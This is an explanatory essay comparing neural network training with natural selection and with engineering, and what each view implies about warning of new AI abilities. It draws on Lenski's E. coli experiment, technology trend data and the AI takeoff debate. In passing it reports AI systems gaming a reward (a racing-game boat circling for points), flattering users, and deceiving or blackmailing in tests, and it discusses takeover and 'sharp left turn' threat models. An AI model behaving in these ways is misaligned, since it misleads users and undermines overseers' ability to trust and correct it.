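# Whether neural network training resembles blind evolutionary search or deliberate engineering

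## What does it mean to say that AI systems are grown rather than built?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks with billions or even trillions of parameters. People choose the conditions for training, but an automatic procedure called gradient descent sets the parameters. Several prominent writers on AI therefore describe these systems as "grown" rather than "built", and some of them compare training with natural selection. Others regard AI as one more engineered technology. The two comparisons lead to different expectations about how new abilities will arrive and how much warning developers will have.

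### How developers train a language model

Training begins with random parameters, so the network's first output is noise. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the network learns to predict text. The training software feeds it a passage from a huge collection of documents, holds back what comes next, and has the network assign a probability to every word that might follow. (Real systems work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

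Suppose the passage is "The cat sat on the" and the original document continues with "mat". A network early in training might give "mat" a probability of 10% and spread the other 90% over thousands of other words. The software then computes the loss, a number that measures the error. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct word, here −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. A network that gave "mat" 100% would have a loss of zero. Next the software calculates, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would reduce the loss, and it moves each parameter a little in the better direction. On the same passage, the adjusted network might give "mat" 11%, for a loss of about 2.21. This adjustment is one step of gradient descent. In practice, each step uses the average loss over many passages, and a training run repeats the step a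 very large number of times.

Training moves towards parameters that capture regularities in text, such as the fact that cats sit on things, because those parameters lower the loss, and no one has to enter the information. The same process captures regularities in text about chemistry or computer programs.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. Developers give the model tasks, such as programming problems, and score its attempts, often with an automatic grader. Training then changes the parameters to make the behaviour behind high scores more likely. A score measures success without specifying how to succeed, so training can produce odd behaviour. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls a small system that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to score points in a boat-racing video game. The boat kept circling through a high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and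 catching fire, and never finished the race. The researchers had chosen points as the target, but they learned about the circling by watching it.

### Natural selection and engineering

Natural selection requires variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents), and differential reproduction (some variants leave more offspring because of how they differ). When all three hold, traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common over generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Mutation produced squirrels with many inclinations, and those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters and had more young. The urge spread without any squirrel needing to understand winter, and the mutations behind it did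 not occur because winter was coming.

Engineering starts from the function. An engineer who needs a bridge to carry a given load chooses steel of known strength, works out the forces on each member, and calculates what the bridge will bear before construction begins. Software can be engineered the same way. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, also contained many numbers, but *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the program's builders could have explained exactly what each number meant and how changing it would alter the program's play.

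An essay in Communications of the ACM (2022), a magazine for computer scientists, called large trained models "undesigned" and noted that their abilities often surprised their own creators. It contrasted this with civil engineering, where engineers do not expect a finished bridge to have abilities they never planned. The essay predicted that the study of such models would become a kind of natural science, in which researchers observe and probe an object that already exists.

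### Who calls AI grown, and what they infer

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei credits the phrase to Chris Olah, his fellow co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who likes to describe generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares a model to a plant on a trellis. The gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. Similarly, developers choose the architecture (the general layout of the network), the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's mechanisms emerge from these. Amodei argues that developers who cannot read those mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict behaviour such as deception, or rule it out, so he wants interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, to mature before the models become overwhelmingly powerful.

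Jack Clark, Amodei's colleague at Anthropic, gives a similar account but emphasizes the order of events. Developers grow a larger system first and then test it, and each time they find more ability than before. Clark thinks the right response is some fear and public pressure on companies to publish what they know about their systems' effects and failures.

Holly Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, prefers to describe training as a search. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and backs a pause in AI development, asks readers to imagine a space containing every possible combination of parameter values. Training moves through this space from one combination to a slightly better one nearby. She calls natural selection "basically the same process", since both move towards whatever does better, and cites a set of conditions, worked out by Oly Sourbut, under which the two are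 equivalent. Actual training may not meet those conditions, so the equivalence is a weaker claim than sameness. Her main inference, that finding a capable network by search does not tell people what it can do, does not depend on the two processes being the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the comparison furthest. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they write that AI developers play the role of natural selection rather than that of an engineer. Gradient descent strengthens whatever scores well and tends to settle on the easiest mechanism to reach, much as natural selection gave squirrels a compulsion to hoard rather than a plan for the winter. On this account, chatbots acquired something like a drive to flatter because their training rewarded human approval and the data could not separate helping users from pleasing them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI made this way to pursue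 goals that nobody intended. Their book, as quoted by Lawfare, concludes that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

Chatbots do flatter users, but it takes much more argument to get from that to human extinction, and agreeing that AI is grown does not supply it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei again describes training as closer to growing than to building, and lists obsessions, deception and blackmail among the behaviours it has produced. But he rejects the claim that training inevitably produces a drive for power. He argues that this reasoning treats a loose argument about incentives as proof and assumes a single-minded pursuit of one goal, whereas models in practice take on a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He still considers dangerous misbehaviour a real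 risk, because unpredictable systems can go wrong in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely only on biology, and expect trouble from any method of growing a superhuman AI, including methods with no counterpart in nature.

### Three meanings of "blind"

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs as being forced to "stumble blindly around" until something works, and people often call evolution "blind" too. The word has at least three meanings here.

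A search is blind in its changes when it makes them without information about which ones will help. Mutation is blind in this way. The makers of a thing can be blind to its workings, meaning that they cannot explain how the finished object does what it does. They can also be blind to its abilities, meaning that they cannot predict what it will be able to do.

In the example of the cat and the mat, the software calculated which way to move each parameter before it moved any of them. Mutation has no equivalent step, so gradient descent is not blind in its changes. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, also a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an optimiser adjusting a hundred billion numbers "by trial and error", but that phrase fits evolution better than training. The page is more accurate about what engineers understand. It explains that AI engineers do write ordinary,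 readable code, but that this code is the machinery that adjusts the parameters. An expert can know this machinery thoroughly and still know very little about the network it produces.

Research has made developers somewhat less blind to how their models work. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers identified more than 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Sometimes such knowledge is enough to repair a fault. Language models often used to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked inside a small model while it made this mistake and found strong activity in places associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9.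 When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky recounts in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that he applauded the demonstration and added that the same fault in a five-line handwritten program would have been trivial to fix.

Makers can know a thing's abilities without understanding how it works, and the reverse is also possible. At times, though, they have lacked both kinds of knowledge. Willison's *4 items tagged "jackclark"* reproduces a remark Clark made in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Clark said that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea of the full extent of the model's abilities, and that the public would discover them over the following years.

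Nuclear weapons are engineered devices whose designers choose the parts for known functions, but the designers' calculations can still be wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 American test Castle Bravo, in which the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

In the essay that describes training as growth, Amodei also reports that for a decade, models improved predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers added computing power and training tasks. Developers can apparently forecast this kind of progress without knowing how a language model produces a single answer. But a forecast that next year's model will score higher on programming tests does not cover an ability nobody has written a test for, and it does not help developers predict that the model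 will flatter its users. Amodei's statements that skills improve smoothly and that behaviour is unpredictable are therefore compatible.

### What the answer means for warning

Of the three kinds of blindness, only blindness to abilities directly affects whether developers will have warning. Developers who can foresee that a model will be able to break into computer systems, for example, can prepare safeguards before they train it. Otherwise, they depend on tests after training has already produced the ability, and on having thought of the right tests. The other two kinds matter as evidence about whether developers can foresee abilities. Someone who argues that developers will have no warning because AI systems are grown has to show that ignorance of how a model works leads to ignorance of what it will be able to do. Castle Bravo and the record of smooth improvement both suggest that this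 connection is weak.

Without a theory that settles the matter, people often reason from a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new one, as when a builder estimates the cost of a kitchen from the last twenty kitchens. People who hold the evolution view class AI with evolved organisms and expect its abilities to arise the way those of organisms did. People who hold the engineering view class it with designed products, whose makers usually set out to obtain an ability and can watch it improve through successive versions. A developer who holds the engineering view will therefore concentrate on the planned abilities, while one who holds the evolution view has reason to test widely for abilities that nobody asked for.

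In *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and treat it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They do not dispute the account of training, and describe the advantage of machine learning as letting a programmer collect examples instead of working out the logic of each new task. They also do not deny that methods may improve suddenly, but they claim that a jump in the laboratory does not immediately affect the economy, because firms must first build products around it and people must then reorganise their work. Productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station. They therefore think that society would still have time to respond to a surprising ability. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter,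 AI as Normal Technology, argues that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts.

The argument works best for harms that depend on wide adoption. It is less reassuring about harm from a system that its developer is still testing, or harm caused by a single user of a newly released model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves also give examples of poor foresight. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

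In a later guide on the newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that AI's technical abilities have been easier to foresee than its social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to describe the years up to 2026. He was very accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about society. One good forecaster is weak evidence, and the two authors trust measurement more than prediction. They plan to turn their public leaderboard of AI agents into an early warning system that would detect when agents have crossed a threshold of ability, rather than forecast that they will.

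## How do evolved organisms and engineered products gain new abilities?

Evolution and engineering have both produced steady progress and sudden jumps. Biologists have measured evolutionary progress smooth enough to forecast, and some engineered products have made advances that would have taken centuries at the previous rate. There is still some truth in evolution's reputation for surprises and engineering's reputation for planned, steady improvement.

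### Twelve populations of bacteria

Bacteria multiply fast enough for researchers to run experiments on their evolution, whereas the rise of human intelligence, which writers on AI often cite as a sudden leap, happened once and can't be rerun. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor, and his laboratory kept them evolving for decades. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how the researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth containing a little glucose every day. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The strain does not exchange genes, so all new variation comes from mutation. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive. They measure fitness by growing evolved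 bacteria in competition with the ancestor.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) tracked fitness over 50,000 generations. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that they compared a hyperbola, which levels off at a ceiling, with a power law, which keeps rising. Gains slow over time in both. In a power law, the logarithm of fitness increases in proportion to the logarithm of time, so fitness grows by about the same factor between 10,000 and 20,000 generations as between 20,000 and 40,000. The power law fitted much better. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a power law fitted to only the early part of the record accurately predicted fitness far into the future.

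Undirected mutations therefore added up to a predictable curve. On a finer scale, fitness rose in steps during the first 2,000 generations or so, because single mutations brought large benefits. A simple model reproduces the long-run power law by assuming that lineages with different useful mutations compete with one another and that a useful mutation adds less to a bacterium that is already very fit.

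The curve describes how much fitter the bacteria became, but not what new abilities they would gain. The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* cannot feed on when oxygen is present. Biologists treat this inability as one of the traits that define the species. After about 31,000 generations, a mutant that could barely use citrate appeared in one of the twelve populations. Soon after generation 33,000, its descendants were the majority and the population had grown several-fold. According to National Geographic's *a new step in evolution* (2008), Lenski and his students noticed after 33,127 generations that a flask was turning cloudy, which sometimes happens when foreign bacteria get in. By then the population had contained citrate users for at least 1,600 generations, or about eight months of daily transfers.

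Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, investigated why the ability to use citrate had taken so long to evolve and had arisen only once. It might have required one extremely rare mutation, which would be equally unlikely in bacteria from any point in the population's history, or earlier mutations might have made it easier to evolve, in which case later bacteria would evolve it more often. To test this, they revived frozen bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again.

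Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells that he grew from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Across all the replays, the team started from 270 clones, each descended from a single cell. They obtained 17 citrate-using mutants from 13 of these clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. The mutation was extremely rare even in those 13, but earlier changes had clearly made it more likely.

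Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, then identified the genetic change behind this ability. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it is inactive when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put one copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. The researchers built the same arrangement into a bacterium that had the earlier mutations but could not yet use citrate. It took more than 60 hours to begin growing on citrate, whereas bacteria in the main experiment are transferred to a new flask every 24 hours. Even so, it had a 1% advantage in competition. Later citrate users carried more copies of the arrangement, nine in one case, and when the researchers gave a bacterium many copies, it grew strongly on citrate.

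The ability that clouded the flask thus developed gradually. Regular tests for growth on citrate could have detected it while it was weak, but the mutations that prepared the way for it would have been much harder to find. Blount and colleagues inferred at least two such mutations, and neither has any known effect that a simple test could detect. To identify a prepared bacterium, the researchers had to grow huge numbers of its descendants and check whether any used citrate.

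*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years the ability had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) questions how much its absence from the other eleven reveals about the role of history. The replays are better evidence because they compare early and late bacteria directly. They show that history changed the odds of evolving the ability in this population, though they cannot rule out quicker routes to it under other conditions.

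Much else in the experiment did repeat. All twelve populations became fitter, grew larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. Some novelties also look more predictable over longer periods. Blount describes a study of bryozoans, small colonial sea animals that could evolve two new body structures only after they had a certain kind of spine. The structures appeared 22 million and 33 million years after the spine, but each evolved several times independently. The researchers concluded that such traits were very likely to appear eventually and that history affected only the timing.

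### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched the history of technology for comparable jumps. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020, the group collected about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, social media, a public bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. AI Impacts (2019) explains that it had no formal procedure for choosing among these and deliberately favoured technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. The group ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and book production.

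They measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new product now reaches 800, the technology has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Under this rule, a field that stagnates for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once has a discontinuity of zero.

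The researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, spread over 20 of the 38 trends. Many rested on sparse or messy data, so the researchers also judged which ones clearly departed from an established trend. Fourteen of these clear departures amounted to at least 100 years each. They occurred in 12 trends and came from ten events. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, 12 in 38 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. The other 18 trends had no discontinuities of ten years or more. These included the energy of particle accelerators and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018.

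*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, of which the atomic bomb was the most extreme. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Fission was a newly discovered source of energy, and the American government spent the equivalent of about $23 billion on developing the bomb.

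Other jumps came from steady progress that had little visible effect until it passed a threshold. Until 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as a record-breaking liner of 1909, but early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. Their speed and range improved over the following years without affecting the transatlantic record until an aeroplane could cover the whole distance. It then crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The ability to use citrate likewise existed in weak form well before it transformed the population. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted a later jump of this kind, the intercontinental missile, by watching rocket speeds grow faster than aeroplane speeds.

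Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message. For short messages, that was equivalent to about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Most of the ten jumps did not surprise the people who made them. Isambard Kingdom Brunel knew that his steamship, the *Great Eastern*, would be enormous. It was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. But he was wrong about how useful it would be. The ship apparently never filled its holds, and a boiler explosion on its maiden voyage killed six people. The clearest exception is a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin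 (−243 °C), but in 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at more than 90 kelvin. An engineered jump can therefore be large and fully intended, and a break in a trend line is not in itself evidence of poor foresight.

### The regularity of experience curves

Studies of production costs show steadier progress. An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as its makers gain practice. Theodore Wright noticed the pattern in aeroplane manufacturing in 1936. Each time cumulative production, *Q*, doubles, the cost per unit falls by roughly the same percentage. Unit cost is therefore proportional to *Q*^*ω*, where *ω* is a negative number that varies from product to product. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated *ω* for 51 products. For solar panels it was −0.380, so each doubling made panels about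 23% cheaper (2^−0.380 ≈ 0.77). The cost of transistors fell by nearly 45% per doubling, and that of wind turbines by only about 5%.

This is a power law, like the curve that describes the fitness of Lenski's bacteria. In both cases a single number sums up many separate improvements, and it rises or falls smoothly even though nobody could have listed those improvements in advance. The shape of the curve does not depend on whether anyone planned the improvements.

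Researchers test whether such curves can forecast by fitting them to data up to some past date and comparing the predictions with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by a generalised version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. Under Wright's law costs fall with practice, and under Moore's law they fall with time, but production usually grows exponentially too, and then the two laws predict nearly the same costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of Moore's law on 53 technologies and concluded that sudden changes of trend happen but are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

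The forecasts are still imprecise. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues expected home solar electricity to cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Not every technology gets cheaper. Farmer and Lafond point out that coal prices have shown no long-term trend in 150 years and that nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, while a watt of solar capacity became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. For several decades, experts underestimated future American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

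The samples in these studies have the opposite bias from the AI Impacts sample. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that they used experience curves that other researchers had already published, rather than a representative set of products. A fair sample of technologies would probably contain fewer jumps than the AI Impacts collection and fewer smooth curves than the cost studies. Cost per unit is also of little use for measuring new abilities, since a solar panel that costs a thousandth as much still does the same job.

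### Trial and error in aircraft design

In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti used case studies from aviation to examine how engineers arrive at improvements. He drew on the psychologist Donald Campbell, who had argued in 1960 that creative thought, like evolution, works by blind variation and selective retention. People try ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keep the ones that do. Campbell came to regard this process as the source of all genuine growth in knowledge. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell extend the argument beyond biology to any case in which one thing comes to fit another. Philosophers and psychologists were still arguing about Campbell's thesis half a century later, according to *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021).

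Vincenti uses "blind" in a weaker sense than biologists, who apply it to mutation, which draws on no knowledge. According to *the blind man's knowing* (McCarty, 2003), he means exploratory changes that are not random but that engineers make with inadequate guidance. A designer who tries a new wing shape already knows a good deal about wings and is blind only to what that knowledge doesn't cover.

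Theory could not tell early aircraft designers which propeller shape would perform best, so William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University spent years testing model propellers in a wind tunnel, varying the shape systematically. Such tests allow engineers to discard bad designs before anybody flies them. Theory can serve the same purpose. Vincenti writes in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* that engineers use theories to design aircraft on paper much as they use wind tunnels to design them experimentally. A mutation, by contrast, is tested only in a living organism.

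Engineers mostly use trial and error to work out how to achieve a result that people have already chosen, even when they have to make their mistakes at full size. The 1858 telegraph cable worked for about a month, and a later one broke and sank after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it, but everyone on board knew what the cable was for. In contrast, no one had chosen citrate use as a goal for Lenski's bacteria or was looking for it.

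### What each view predicts for AI

Smooth AI progress would fit either view, since bacterial fitness and the cost of solar panels both changed smoothly. A sudden new ability could distinguish between the two views only if it were also clear whether the developers were trying to produce it. An AI model that abruptly became good at programming after years of work towards that goal would resemble the first transatlantic flight, while one that acquired a skill nobody had aimed at or tested for would be more like the bacteria in the cloudy flask.

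Developers cannot explain most of the mechanisms inside a large language model, as the evolution view predicts. But this is the main reason people compared AI with organisms, so it should not also count as a successful prediction. Foresight is the most useful of the four points in the table, because the two views disagree about it and researchers can check it against forecasts developers made before training.

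| Point | Evolution view | Engineering view | Can evidence tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of overall progress | Smooth on average, with gains that can follow a power law | Smooth on average, with costs or performance that can follow a power law | No. Both predict the same thing. |
| Sudden particular abilities | Some appear abruptly after preparation that ordinary tests miss, including abilities nobody sought | Uncommon, and usually the result of a deliberate project, a new physical principle or a threshold that steady progress has reached | Only in part. Both allow jumps, but they differ on whether anyone was aiming at the ability. |
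| Developers' foresight | Developers can forecast general improvement but often discover particular abilities afterwards | Developers can usually name an ability before they build it, though they may be wrong about its cost, date or usefulness | Yes. This is the clearest difference. |
| Understanding of the mechanism | Researchers work it out afterwards, if at all, by taking the finished system apart | Designers usually understand it beforehand, though tests sometimes run ahead of theory | Yes in principle, but developers' ignorance of mechanisms is already part of the case for the evolution view. |

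## Does the leap from apes to humans tell us what to expect from AI?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted about seven million years ago, which is recent in a history of animals that goes back more than 500 million years. Chimpanzees still live in forests and make simple tools, while humans have built nuclear power stations and walked on the Moon. People who expect AI to advance suddenly often cite this contrast, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

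1. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in design.
2. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees.
3. A modest change to a brain can therefore bring a vast gain in ability.
4. A modest change to an AI system, such as training a larger version of the same network, might do so too.

Most people in the debate accept the facts about brain size and achievement. They disagree about whether the change in the brain produced the achievements and whether AI developers should expect to come across a comparable change.

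The comparison with monkeys makes the argument more worrying. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his summary of the debate, Scott Alexander (2022) notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, but the second produced one that took over the world. AI developers might likewise see ordinary improvements for years as they enlarge their models, until one more enlargement produces something different in kind.

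### A small change with a large effect

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. Christiano expected it to be gradual, with the world economy doubling within four years before it ever doubled within one. (It currently takes about 25 years.) Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at its usual rate until an AI killed everyone. In the published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he repeatedly returns to apes and humans.

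Yudkowsky uses human evolution to infer which designs are possible. Natural selection works by adding relatively few genes to an animal that already does well in its surroundings. Our ancestors were selected for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but the resulting brains could also master nuclear physics and metallurgy, which no ancestor had ever encountered. Yudkowsky concludes that some fairly small addition to an ape's mind must open up many fields at once, and that there are places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

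He also argues that an almost complete design need not bring almost the full benefit. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they have not travelled even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He likewise compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission triggers 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction shrinks to about one 22,000th of its original size after 10,000 rounds, whereas at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. An AI whose improvements each led to slightly less than one further improvement would soon stall, while a marginally better one would improve faster and faster.

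Yudkowsky is right that evolution got from an ape to a human without redesigning the brain from scratch. But for AI to take off suddenly, developers would have to find such a path before they had built many weaker systems with large effects of their own, and the ape case cannot show that they will. Yudkowsky concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers select for general ability, since nobody was selecting apes or humans for it. He also thought that GPT-3, then a leading language model, was shallower than a chimpanzee but covered a wider range of problems than an animal at a similar stage would.

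Much stronger models have followed, and today's chatbots and coding assistants look like the useful weaker versions that Christiano expected. They do not refute Yudkowsky, who predicted that people would always find forerunners of the decisive system in hindsight, but doubts that the forerunners' effects on the world will help much in predicting what comes next.

The ape case is even less useful for predicting how long a takeoff would last. Alexander scales the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when animal life diversified, to the history of AI research since the mid-1950s. On that scale, the seven million years between the last common ancestor and modern humans correspond to about one year of research. He admits that the comparison is forced, and the result depends on the starting point. If the count begins with the origin of life, about 3.5 billion years ago, the same seven million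 years correspond to about seven weeks.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano anticipated the ape argument in his 2018 essay. A chimpanzee's reproductive success hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge. A simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at all three without giving them more offspring, so natural selection would not have favoured it. Once such abilities began to affect reproduction, the neglected improvements could follow one another quickly. Selection also acts mainly on individuals in the present, whereas accumulated knowledge largely benefits groups and later generations, so a person who teaches a neighbour's child may gain almost nothing.

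Christiano infers from this that evolution changes smoothly in whatever is under selection and can change very fast in everything else. Lenski's bacteria fit this rule reasonably well, since their fitness rose much more steadily than their ability to use citrate. AI developers aim for usefulness from the start. If an easy change would make a system far more useful, someone will probably make it while the system is still weak, so no large store of neglected improvements can build up. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow steadily.

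Alexander illustrates the reply with a company that designs better and better products but has no sales department. On the day the chief executive sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. The jump is real, but it could happen only at a company that had ignored profit for years.

Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He agrees that evolution had a different target, but says this only removes one reason to expect a leap and does not give a reason to expect a smooth curve. He asks for examples of inventions in which a forerunner with 95% of the ideas had even 10% of the effect, and says that Bitcoin had no such forerunner the year before it appeared. The history of technology supports him less than the Bitcoin example suggests, since almost half of the trends in the AI Impacts collection had no sizeable jump. Alexander was persuaded that the ape comparison deserves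 little weight. He also notes that Yudkowsky says people should reason about how AI works instead of trading analogies, but keeps bringing up chimpanzees.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable. Ngo gave these claims probabilities of about 50% and 30%, which would make the probability of both 15% if they were independent. But he called his estimates very rough, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff because the argument covers a small part of what matters.

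He doubts the claim about evolution because of how culture works. Suppose each learner has a 90% chance of correctly copying a skill from the previous learner. On average, the first failure then comes at the tenth copy (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). At 95% the average is 20 copies, and at 99% it is 100. Small, steady gains in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly much more valuable. In that case, even a breeder who favoured culture from the beginning would have seen little progress for a long time and then a great deal.

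As for developers' foresight, Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it would be so valuable to chimpanzees. He cites the field's neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons* as an example of AI researchers missing an important idea. Growing computing power could magnify the effect of such an oversight, because an idea that would have brought a modest gain on slow computers might bring a large one if researchers find it ten years later.

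Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Ngo had misread the argument. Shah said that Christiano's argument depends only on what evolution and developers each select for, not on how clever either of them is. He gives the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity and learns it unusually fast. The student's algebra scores would leap suddenly, but his physics scores would not. It would be strange to call his earlier neglect of algebra an oversight, since he was trying to learn physics. In Shah's view, even developers who searched as poorly as evolution would make gradual progress, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

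Shah and Ngo disagreed about a hypothetical case in which people bred monkeys for generations, always choosing those that seemed closest to founding a technological civilisation. Shah expected fairly continuous progress, at least if the breeders also rewarded early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a leap.

Shah is right about the logic, and Christiano's premise about chimpanzees holds up well. His argument is weaker where it assumes that developers select for usefulness itself. Training rewards whatever a loss function or a grader can measure, and Ngo suggests that developers may train on the tasks that are easiest to measure in the hope that the skills will carry over to others. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, and its other abilities were by-products of that training, just as culture in apes was a by-product of selection for something else. Christiano's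 reply therefore gives good reason to expect gradual progress in the abilities that developers test and reward, but much weaker reason to expect it in other abilities.

### Learning that dies with the animal

Chimpanzees do nearly as well as small children at working memory and simple physical problems, but far worse at learning by imitation, which suggests what changed in our ancestors. Many psychologists conclude that humans owe their success mainly to learning from one another, because it lets each generation build on what earlier ones knew. Consistent with this, children who grow up without human company do not become strong thinkers.

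In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope used this explanation to argue that the human leap is no guide to AI. He was responding to people who expect a "sharp left turn," in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general while the methods that kept it safe stop working, and who cite human evolution as a precedent.

Pope argues that when an animal dies, nearly everything its brain has learned disappears, and the species keeps only a slight shift in its inherited traits. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts its connections twice per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion adjustments for every round of natural selection. If people then begin to pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than it could through natural selection alone. On this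 account, human brains improved gradually over a long time rather than suddenly, but the improvement had little visible effect while each generation had to start learning from scratch.

These numbers are guesses, and the calculation treats one adjustment in one brain as worth at least one round of selection across a whole species. But the gap is wide enough that less generous figures give a similar answer. If only a millionth of the learning survived, culture would still be about 1,000 times as fast as natural selection.

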